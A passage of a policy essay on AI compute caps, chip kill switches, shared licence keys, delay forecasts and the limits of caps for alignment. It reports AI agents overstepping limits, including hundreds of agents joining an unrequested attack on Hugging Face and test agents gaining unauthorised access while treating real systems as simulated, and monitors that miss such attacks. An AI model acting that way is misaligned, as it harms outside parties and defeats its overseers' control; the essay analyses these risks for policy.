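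Even with a switch, someone has to notice the problem in time. Axios points out that no single plug can turn off an AI system that runs on many computers, so companies are building several defences. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive an alert must pause the suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic ran its own monitoring system ten times against 40 simulated attacks. It never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time.

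These company switches also centralise control, but on a smaller scale. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells one that lets an operator stop a single request, one agent or everything in a company's account. This gives nobody power over other companies' agents as long as each customer can stop only its own, but MuleSoft would hold embedded centralised control if it could stop every customer's agents at once.

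### Sharing the keys

Several compromises would keep some control in the chips while making abuse harder. Gomes wants no single government, company or regulator to have sole authority over the chips. An order to slow down or stop them would need several signatures, like the fleet-wide commands to robots described earlier. He cites a comparison with the locks on nuclear weapons, which take more than one authorised person to open.

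Sharing keys is very effective against theft. Suppose any one key has a 2% chance of being stolen each year. If five parties each hold a key, thefts are independent, and a valid licence needs three signatures, the chance that thieves get enough keys in a year is about 0.008%.

But with licences that expire, the key holders can also stop the chips by doing nothing.

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Holders a cheat must persuade | Holders who can stop every chip by refusing |
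|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 | 5 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures on a licence makes cheating harder but also makes a wrongful shutdown easier. If the United States and China both had to sign every licence, each could idle the other's chips by refusing to sign. Chips could instead run by default and stop only when three key holders signed a shutdown order. No key holder could then stop the chips by refusing to act, but a smuggler could keep the chips offline so that the order never reached them.

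A strict ban on control by any one party would allow the three-of-five arrangement if the holders were truly independent, but would forbid the arrangement that needs all five. A ban on the channel itself would forbid both, whoever held the keys.

### Public logs, expiry dates and open standards

Gomes also wants a public record of every licence and enforcement action. Each entry in such a log typically contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so secretly changing an old entry would leave a mismatch. If the agency refused opposition-owned companies three times as often as others, outsiders could see the pattern and challenge it, but the record alone would not restart those companies' chips. Gomes would give civil society groups seats on the oversight body and the right to take complaints to independent reviewers.

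A strict ban would allow the log and chips that only report their use or location, because neither can direct or disable anything. People may still object to the monitoring. In October 2026 the British government proposed its own amendment to the cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

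Expiry dates would force legislators to reconsider the rules. But if a law lapsed after five years, the licence function would still be in the chips, and a later government could start using it again. Engineers could design the chips to stop requiring licences after a certain date, but then anyone planning to break the cap could wait until that date. A strict ban would prohibit even a temporary central channel, since someone could misuse it while it was active.

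Open standards would make it harder for one manufacturer to control the whole system. Gomes proposes publishing the rules for how chips prove their compliance, so that any company could build compatible chips and outsiders could check the design. Each company would keep the patents on its own version. An open standard would not determine who signs the licences, so it could comply with a strict ban or violate it.

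### Rules for the largest clusters only

The regulator could also exempt small users. Gomes proposes signed records for training runs above a computing threshold, and would tie only models near the frontier to registered machines. Gamers and most universities would not have to report anything, which largely answers Howard's fear that governments would have to watch personal computers. But a group that trained a model on home computers would also go unnoticed.

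Requiring licences only for very large clusters of AI chips protects many people's privacy without necessarily reducing the regulator's power. Suppose these clusters contain eight million of the world's ten million AI chips. The agency could ignore almost everyone who owns a chip and still stop 80% of the world's AI computing. A strict ban on embedded centralised control would forbid this arrangement unless control of the licences were divided.

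The ban would more clearly allow limits that nobody can change after a chip leaves the factory, such as the fixed groups of 1,000 chips described earlier. Those chips have no licensing key to steal, and no later government could use the limit to switch off its opponents' chips. But the regulator also couldn't tighten the limit when better training methods appeared, or lift it for a medical project that needed more computing. To change the cap for existing chips, it would have to go back to inspectors and legal orders.

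## How much time a cap could buy

A fixed ceiling on training compute postpones an ability without ruling it out, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the computing that the ability needs.

### How a fixed ceiling weakens

The length of the postponement depends on two numbers. R is how many times the permitted computing an ability needs today, and g is the factor by which better methods reduce that need each year. After t years, the ability needs R ÷ g^t times the permitted computing. It comes within the limit when g^t equals R, so the time in years is

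t = ln R ÷ ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm. An ability that now needs 100 times the permitted computing stays out of reach for about 4.2 years if g is 3, but for only 2 years if g is 10.

Developers would have needed some of that time anyway to build larger data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If legislators set the ceiling at the size of today's largest run, and runs would otherwise have kept growing at that rate, developers would have reached the ability after ln R ÷ ln(5g) years without the ceiling. The table shows how much time the ceiling adds for R = 100.

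| Yearly improvement in methods (g) | Months until the ability fits under the ceiling | Months until developers reach it with no ceiling | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| 20 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 50 | 14 | 10 | 4 |

Each tenfold reduction in the cap would add only a year at g = 10. At that rate, the 10^24 FLOP cap in *Taking control* would last three years longer than Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP cap. At g = 3, it would last about six years longer.

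Alternatively, regulators could keep the ceiling equally strict by dividing it by g every year. At g = 10, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would fall to 10^24 after three years. The 20,000 chips in the earlier training example could finish a run of that size in 35 hours, so inspectors would have to find much smaller projects than at the start.

The United States had trouble with a fixed computing limit in the 1990s. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 7,000 MTOPS. Ordinary machines were catching up with the limit so quickly that in 1999 an Apple advertisement showed a desktop computer surrounded by tanks, as if it were a weapon. Presidents raised the limit several times, and by early 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times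 the 1996 figure.

A ceiling on AI would also go out of date, but regulators would have to lower it rather than raise it. Raising the export limit was an easy choice for presidents because computer makers wanted it to rise. A regulator who lowered an AI ceiling every year would outlaw projects that had been legal the year before. The procedure for lowering it would also have to be quick. Congress at one point required 180 days' notice before a president could raise the export limit, and at g = 10 AI training methods would improve about threefold in that time.

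### How fast training methods improve

Researchers have several ways of estimating g, none of them very reliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell, using only models that reached it with less computing than any before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relies mainly on a statistical model of how ability depends on computing and methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) first works out how much extra computing helps by comparing models of different sizes that share the same methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares small models trained with old and new methods and extrapolates the difference to larger ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these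 studies and adds its author's best guess.

| Source | Estimate of g | Time until an ability with R = 100 fits |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 5.7 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 3.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 (probably 2 to 50) | 2 years |
| MIRI | 20 (probably 2 to 200) | 1.5 years |

The ranges are wide partly because companies rarely publish how much computing they used. A few models can also distort the estimates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Comparing only those two would imply that methods improve fivefold a month, or more than 200-million-fold a year. Epoch AI's analysis excludes such cases, but the more ordinary estimates also depend on a handful of models.

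MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers reduce the computing needed for something a model can already do. Catching up is easier when developers can distil a stronger model, but the Epoch AI essay points out that distillation doesn't help anyone go beyond the strongest existing model with the same amount of computing. If a cap applied worldwide and nobody had yet built a model with the forbidden ability, developers would have no such model to distil, and MIRI's figure of 20 would probably be too high. It would be more appropriate for a cap in one country, whose developers could learn from stronger models built abroad.

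The formula also needs a figure for training models, not for running them. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running finished models to reach a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That cost also falls when chips become cheaper or companies cut their prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that similar costs fell five- to tenfold a year. When it looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and allowed for cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms. A regulator who used 13 for g would expect an ability with R = 100 to arrive in 1.8 years, which is coincidentally close to the result with Epoch AI's figure for training.

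### Whether a ceiling would slow the methods too

Some improvements work better in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM, and finds the transformer 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few inventions in ever larger runs. If a ceiling stopped runs from growing, that part of g would disappear, and the ceiling would last longer than the formula suggests.

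Epoch AI finds this plausible but notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. In the year before the essay, models also became more capable without much growth in training compute. The essay's author thinks better training data explains this more easily, and a cap wouldn't stop companies from improving their data.

Whitfill and colleagues expect limits on computing to have a larger effect, because researchers also need computing to test new methods. In their model, halving the growth of all research computing halves the growth of "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028. They project that agents would manage month-long tasks in 2033, four years later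 than if earlier trends had continued. If agents must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

A ceiling on single runs wouldn't necessarily produce such a delay, since companies could keep increasing the computing they use for experiments. A cap on all research computing, like the one in SB 27, would be closer to what the model describes. But Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of researchers never holds back progress, so in their model, adding millions of AI researchers would not speed it up. This assumption rules out the rapid self-improvement that SB 27 is meant to slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), however, warns that AI may take over the search for better methods fairly early, because that work is mostly ordinary research and engineering. In that case, g could rise well above its current value.

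### Other ways past the ceiling

Developers can also get better results from a model by using more computing when it answers questions. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. A one-off gain of that size would reduce R from 100 to 10. At g = 10, the ceiling would then last one year instead of two.

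Distillation can save even more computing. The language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed only about 3% of the computing. Aguirre's method of counting would close this loophole, but only if regulators knew which model the new one had learned from.

Cheaper chips make it easier to afford a training run spread over many small sites, though spreading it out doesn't reduce the computing it needs. Epoch AI reports that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Together with g = 10, this would make training a model of fixed ability about 15 times cheaper every year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6.7 million next year and $30,000 in three years, by which time the law would have to restrain hobbyists as well as large companies.

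Once a model is published, others can run it without training it. *The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### How governments could lose the ability to act

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI identifies 15 developments, in four groups, that would prevent governments from restraining AI even if they later wanted to. He also judges how hard each development would be to reverse.

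| Group | Examples | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of chips | Smuggling, factories in more countries, owners who defeat the monitoring | Mostly difficult |
| Ceilings that stop working | Better methods, training spread over small sites, new kinds of AI | Difficult or almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Building one, releasing it, or a model that survives on its own | Almost impossible |
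| Politics | Dependence on AI, lobbying, countries that refuse inspection | Mostly reversible, though dependence and new rivalries would be difficult |

Several of these would make the others worse. If smuggling puts more chips where inspectors can't find them, each improvement in training methods helps more people break the rules. A war between the United States and China would make inspections impossible and give both countries a stronger reason to build military AI.

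Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly. Even a model that could do little harm itself counts if it could help build a harmful successor, or if someone could modify it to do harm or help build such a successor. He thinks governments would have to prevent anyone from training such a model, because they could never be sure that its owner had deleted every copy. During training, a company keeps copies on many chips and saves earlier versions, and an employee could have taken one before inspectors arrived. If a copy might still exist, governments would have to monitor every group of chips that could run it.

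He also expects that governments would need to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Most of the ceilings above would last longer than that against an ability with R = 100. But if the best models are already close to being dangerous, R may be only 3, and at g = 10 the ceiling would last less than six months.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is. Before training a model, developers can't say exactly what it will be able to do, and no government knows how many missing chips would be too many. Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early. Without committing anyone to a cap, they could track existing chips, offer small customers computing over the internet instead of selling them hardware, and keep chip-making machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.

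Barnett's advice is sensible if preparation is as cheap as he expects, but he doesn't estimate how likely the 15 developments are or when they might happen. Some of the preparation could also conflict with a ban on embedded centralised control, since he wants new chips to work only if their location can be verified.

### How long the proposed measures might delay AI

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic calls this wait an experiment. It could grow over time,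 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants legislation to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of these measures with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to forecast superintelligence. The table also includes Lifland and colleagues' estimate for SB 27 and the AI Futures Project's broader estimates for national and international limits.

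| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous abilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | AI doing all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI doing all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
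| SB 27 | AI development in general | Perhaps a year, "quite optimistically" |
| American limits without China | Advanced AI | At most a year or so |
| International agreement | Advanced AI | Years, possibly decades |

All these figures come from one group or its model, so they do not independently confirm one another. The longest delay would come from the group's plan for an international agreement, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as an attempt to put off superintelligence until 2040.

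Anthropic's six-week postponement causes a delay of only two or three days because the company's researchers keep working. At g = 10, methods improve by about 30% in six weeks, so the postponed run could achieve about as much as a run 30% larger would have on the original date. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but a small correction would still leave it far below six weeks.

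Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how far the delay would set Anthropic back against its competitors, whereas Lifland is estimating when dangerous abilities will arrive. One company can fall well behind without changing that date much, because its competitors carry on.

SB 27 would restrict the research itself, continuously and at several companies. With less computing power for experiments, researchers would improve their methods more slowly. Their next model would be weaker or arrive later, and the waiting period would further delay its use in their research. Each lost improvement would also slow the search for the next one, so the delays would build up.

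The two estimates also differ in how firm they are. Two or three days is a model's median result for a delay of known length, while a year is a hopeful judgement about SB 27, a bill whose two most important numbers are still blank. If legislators let companies use 95% of their computing for research and made them wait only a week, the bill would gain very little time.

A waiting period causes a total delay longer than the wait itself because it applies again to each new model. But companies don't lose the whole wait each time, since they can continue with a slightly older model. Gould and Bostock found that a wait about four times as long produces a delay only 3.4 times as long. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

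Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Anthropic's Claude would reach the critical ability level. Even if the company lost the full 14 days on each generation, the total delay would be only 84 days.

Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on assumptions about how AI research works. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changed the AI Futures Project's model so that AI systems improve more slowly at judging whether a research result will be useful in practice. This moved the date at which AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month shift is longer than any delay in the table except the one from an international agreement. The estimated delays may be more reliable than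 the dates, because an error in the model can move both the restricted and the unrestricted forecast. But the delays could also be wrong, especially if AI speeds up its own development much less than the model assumes.

### Catching up after the cap ends

Companies might recover much of the lost time after a cap ends. Suppose a cap lasts three years, and the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. If companies keep buying chips at the same rate for other purposes, they could start a run 125 times the size of the cap as soon as it ends. If methods also become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), the run would use methods 27 times as efficient as when the cap began. Companies would then make about three years' progress in one step, without anyone having tested any models in between.

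The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which last longer and so let more unused computing power build up. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would put both sides' chips at risk if the agreement collapsed. A gentler solution would be to raise the ceiling gradually. If it rose fivefold a year, runs would grow at their usual speed, but three years behind. Gradual increases work only while the authority remains in charge, so they would not help if a new government repealed the law.

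Rules can also reduce the build-up of unused methods. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period that blocks the use of a new model but lets its developer continue training. Blocking training as well would create an "algorithmic overhang", in which better methods accumulate and take effect all at once when training resumes.

Companies probably couldn't use all the improvements accumulated under a cap as soon as it ended. Many methods that work in small models fail in large ones, so developers would have to test them again. Some methods are useful only in large models. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. If a low cap prevented developers from finding out which methods work in large models, they would have to do much of that research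 later.

Some opponents fear that progress would not catch up at all. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) raises the concern that AI depends on the momentum of investment, which would be difficult to restart after a pause, leaving only the gradual improvement of chips. If investment collapsed, progress could not also recover immediately, because companies that had stopped investing would not have huge numbers of spare chips. SB 27 makes such a collapse less likely than a complete pause would, since companies could still earn money by selling access to new models.

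### Rival countries

A country that slows its own AI companies may be overtaken by one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory adds that pacing will work only if countries do it together.

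The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped completely, the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up, longer than the current lead because China would have less American work to copy. The group therefore expects American limits alone to gain at most a year or so. The United States could use part of that time and speed up again if China came too close.

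Slowing down might even increase the American lead over China if companies spent the time on security. If a company races to build a superhuman system but can't protect it, Chinese spies may steal it almost immediately. It would then have been better to finish a few months later with a system they couldn't steal. But the lead would shrink if security didn't improve during the delay.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He agrees with Amodei that the country can restrain China in other ways, and supports the three chip export bills before Congress.

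Lifland accepts the constraint but concludes that Amodei can't rely on domestic measures, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

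This plan depends on noticing in time that China is catching up. If Chinese companies kept their best model secret for six months, the United States could mistake a narrow lead for a comfortable one. A short domestic delay leaves more margin for such mistakes than a delay that uses up the whole lead. A delay of several years would require Chinese cooperation, even with good intelligence on Chinese progress.

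### The cost of waiting for the benefits

A successful cap would also delay any good the forbidden systems could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Even so, he supports slowing down because he no longer thinks companies can reduce the risks quickly enough at the present pace.

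IFP replies that reducing the risks doesn't have to slow innovation overall. Spreading existing AI more widely would still be very valuable, and rapid progress may not last if people fail to control the dangers. A hospital that hasn't adopted AI could benefit for years from models already on sale, but those models wouldn't help a patient who needs a drug that only a more capable model could discover.

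Suppose more capable AI would save five million lives a year, a cap would delay this by one year, and the catastrophe the cap is meant to prevent would kill all eight billion people. The cap would then save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. This counts only people alive now and leaves out other benefits and costs, such as lost income.

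Someone who expects the delay to make catastrophe even one percentage point less likely would therefore accept postponing a great many cures. For example, the AI Futures Project imagines a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed, and about 40% if careful regulation slows it while the United States stays ahead of China. With numbers like these, the postponed benefits hardly affect the decision. But if the initial danger is below 1 in 1,600, no delay could pass the test.

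*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* grants that the danger may be moderate but says that never developing superintelligence would be worse. This is an argument against a permanent ban, or a pause that accidentally becomes permanent, but it has much less force against a 60-day waiting period.

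## Why a cap does not solve alignment

A cap and a ban on embedded centralised control can limit the damage from an AI system with the wrong aims, but they don't correct those aims or reveal what they are. Any delay they create helps only if people use it to learn how to build safer systems.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system starts removing patients who seem unlikely to complain. The model is far smaller than any proposed cap allows, and only the hospital can command it, so it complies with both the cap and the ban on centralised control. The system can't harm patients anywhere else, but it is still misaligned, and another hospital that buys the same model will probably have the same problem.

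### Misaligned systems under the cap

Two incidents in July 2026 were far more serious. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that nobody had asked them to carry out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how agents the institute was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, apparently without causing lasting harm.

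A cap set at the level of today's largest training runs would leave all of these models in use, as would MIRI's much stricter draft treaty.

Developers can struggle to work out what a model was trying to do, even afterwards. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. In July it reported that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, because they kept saying so in their reasoning. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to ignore or misread evidence that the systems were real. It could read the models' reasoning, rerun parts of each incident and examine the models' internal workings, but it found no single root cause. One of its newer automated monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because it classed the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.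 A regulator would usually have less access than the developer, so it would find a model's aims even harder to work out.

Partial progress on alignment can also make the danger worse. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) warns of a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for a company to profit from it but not safe enough to benefit society. Suppose an agent earns its developer $50 per job but causes an accident in one job in 100. Each accident does $20 million of damage, of which the developer pays $1 million. The developer would lose about $10,000 per job, so it keeps the agent off the market. If researchers reduce accidents to one in 100,000 jobs, the developer expects to pay only $10 per job and starts selling the agent. Society then loses $200 per job on average. Stricter liability would help, but a limit on computing would not.

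### Evidence about a stronger system

To raise a cap safely, a regulator needs to know how a model will behave before anyone uses it, and perhaps before anyone builds it.

Suppose a model under the cap completes 10,000 test tasks without seriously misbehaving. The regulator can then be 95% confident that it seriously misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 tasks of the same kind. If customers give it a million such tasks a day, it could still seriously misbehave up to about 300 times a day. The result also applies only to that model, but the regulator wants to know about one trained with ten times as much computing power.

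A stronger model may behave differently because it can do more. A cashier who has never stolen from a till containing $50 might still steal from the vault. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only when AI systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, regulators can't wait for a stronger model to fail and then correct the mistake.

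Anthropic's experience shows that even existing models' behaviour is hard to predict. Its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found, and the company says that designing tests that represent real use is an unsolved research problem. It has since tested several models in a re-creation of its most serious incident. The model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This is a large improvement, but no regulator would accept a 30% rate. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

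Raising the cap in small steps would reduce the problem. If it rose threefold each time, every new model would be fairly similar to one people had already studied, and the older model could help test the new one. But seven such steps would raise the cap about 2,000-fold, and a dangerous change could appear at any of them.

### A permanent cap, a date or proof of safety

Legislators also have to decide what would end the cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty, so the drafters of an AI agreement would have little to copy. Finke wants a condition that reflects the actual risk and is easy to verify, but these two aims usually conflict. It is much harder to check whether alignment research has made enough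 progress than whether a date has passed.

A permanent cap would spare regulators from judging whether stronger systems were safe. Sanders and Casar take this approach to superintelligence. But useful systems would remain illegal even if someone learned to build them safely. The cap may also not last, since a later legislature can repeal a law and the members of a treaty can end it if they all agree.

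The simplest alternative is a fixed end date. A 2023 open letter, quoted in a draft U.S. Senate bill (2026), asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nobody could have known that six months of research would be enough. Finke adds that companies confident of the end date could spend the time preparing to speed up, and that a vote on renewal would give them an obvious occasion to lobby.

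The third option is to keep the cap until there is proof of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence: "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or how to measure public support.

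Finke considers appointing a council of experts to decide. The council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years with and without the cap. But if its members' estimates ranged from 0.1% to 30%, the decision would depend mostly on whom governments had appointed. Governments might also refuse to join an agreement that let a council overrule their own view of the risk. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a published list of problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. This would be easier to verify, but the list might leave out whatever turned out to matter most, and companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy its wording whether or not their systems were safe.

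Politics could override any of these conditions. Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that governments and scientists tend either to lift moratoriums quickly, as they did with the 1974 pause on some genetic engineering, or to turn them into indefinite bans. If he is right, a cap intended to last until researchers solve alignment could easily end too soon or never end.

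Finke recommends combining a cap that lasts for a fixed period with a new organisation, founded at the start, that would use that time to work out the conditions for safe development. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The plan sensibly postpones the hardest question until people know more, but doesn't answer it. The organisation might also have the incentive Pope warned about, to keep its authority by never declaring the problem solved.

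### Restraint, research and knowing the risk

In 2026 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, published an essay on restraining AI development. It builds on three "security factors" he defined in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

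Restraint, risk evaluation and safety progress are each of limited use without the others. Suppose researchers need two years to make the next model safe, but a company could build it in six months. Without restraint, the company builds it eighteen months too early. Without good risk evaluation, nobody knows that two years are needed, so a regulator might lift the cap after one year or keep it for ten. Without safety progress, the model would be just as dangerous after two years as it would have been at the start.

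Carlsmith therefore prefers continuing restraint to a single pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of ability before going further. The standard could change with circumstances. For example, if illegal projects were catching up, waiting would become more dangerous, and it might make sense to accept a somewhat less certain safety case.

Carlsmith also disputes the common assumption that rival countries will always want to race. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a credible offer to slow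 down could change the outcome. He acknowledges that this reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

He accepts several objections to restraint, particularly between countries. The political will may never appear. Secret research on better training methods is hard to detect, and he thinks this could rule out a pause of several decades, though a pause of a few years seems more achievable.

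Safely lifting the cap by approving new models would be difficult too. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a neutral regulator, much as an aircraft maker does. An international body would employ people from rival countries, so the United States might expect any secret it disclosed to reach Chinese developers. If those secrets helped illegal projects train models with less computing, the approval process would make the cap easier to break.

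Carlsmith's greatest concern about doing harm is that restraint could concentrate power. He worries less about national regulators, who can approve a product without owning it, than about a single international AI project or one country enforcing the rules through military supremacy. A ban on embedded centralised control should prevent both of those arrangements. He also accepts that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian countries.

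Finally, he warns against demanding near-certainty before lifting a cap, because the world faces other dangers while it waits. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year. Suppose safe superintelligence would remove that risk. If another year of research cut the risk from AI from 10% to 9%, waiting would be well worth it. But if research had already cut it to 1% and another year would only bring it down to 0.95%, waiting would add more danger than it removed.

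Despite these objections, Carlsmith thinks restraint could matter a great deal even if it gained only a few extra years, and that governments should at least build the means to slow down. But he rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up on alignment research and campaign only for a ban.

### What to do with the time

Carlsmith would use the time gained from a cap mainly for alignment research. AI systems would do much of this work, because human researchers are few and slow. The cap would have to leave these systems enough computing power, and they would have to be both capable enough to be useful and trustworthy. If a misaligned system checked a safety method and concealed a flaw, the research could leave people less safe than before.

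Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use the time to make people more intelligent, because they doubt today's researchers can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, including the time the enhanced researchers would need to do their work. Copying a human brain into software could produce researchers who work faster, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology. Others would use a pause to prepare society for advanced AI, or to decide whether to build it at all.

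Some critics think a pause would harm the alignment research it is supposed to help. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that researchers improve alignment by observing a model's mistakes, correcting them and trying again. A pause would have confined them to models like GPT-4, which she considered already well aligned. She pointed out that before GPT-3 (2020), researchers had no general-purpose model to study and relied largely on theory, much of which later proved unhelpful. She also thought alignment and capability were almost inseparable, so holding back one would hold back the other.

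Supporters of a cap answer that researchers still have much to learn from existing models. Researchers can study why a model deceives its users, test ways of correcting it and look for the same fault in other models without training anything more powerful.

The events of 2026 support part of each view. Belrose was right that stronger models reveal new problems. GPT-4 could not have sustained an attack with hundreds of other agents for several days, so researchers confined to it could not have observed that failure directly. But researchers discovered the failure through an attack on a real company, and a more capable model might do damage that nobody could repair.

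Her optimism about existing methods has held up less well. She argued that developers can inspect and change everything inside a model, and that training would almost certainly make a secret plan to kill people less likely. Anthropic had that access and still could not fully explain its models' behaviour. But it also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the exercises had not covered. This supports her view that training can improve a model's behaviour even when nobody fully understands the model.

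The same finding suggests that a cap today would harm research less than one in 2023 would have. Researchers now have models that can work for days and sometimes misbehave seriously, so they have plenty of important questions to study, including where the biased reasoning came from and how to design tests that predict real behaviour. But they can't learn from present models whether the answers will still apply to much stronger ones, and this limitation would matter more the longer the cap lasted.

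Guest and colleagues note that the same technique often both advances alignment and makes models more powerful. Regulators would therefore struggle to separate the two kinds of research, as with SB 27's exception for safety work. Banning such techniques would stop much of the research that the cap was meant to make time for, but allowing them would weaken the cap sooner.

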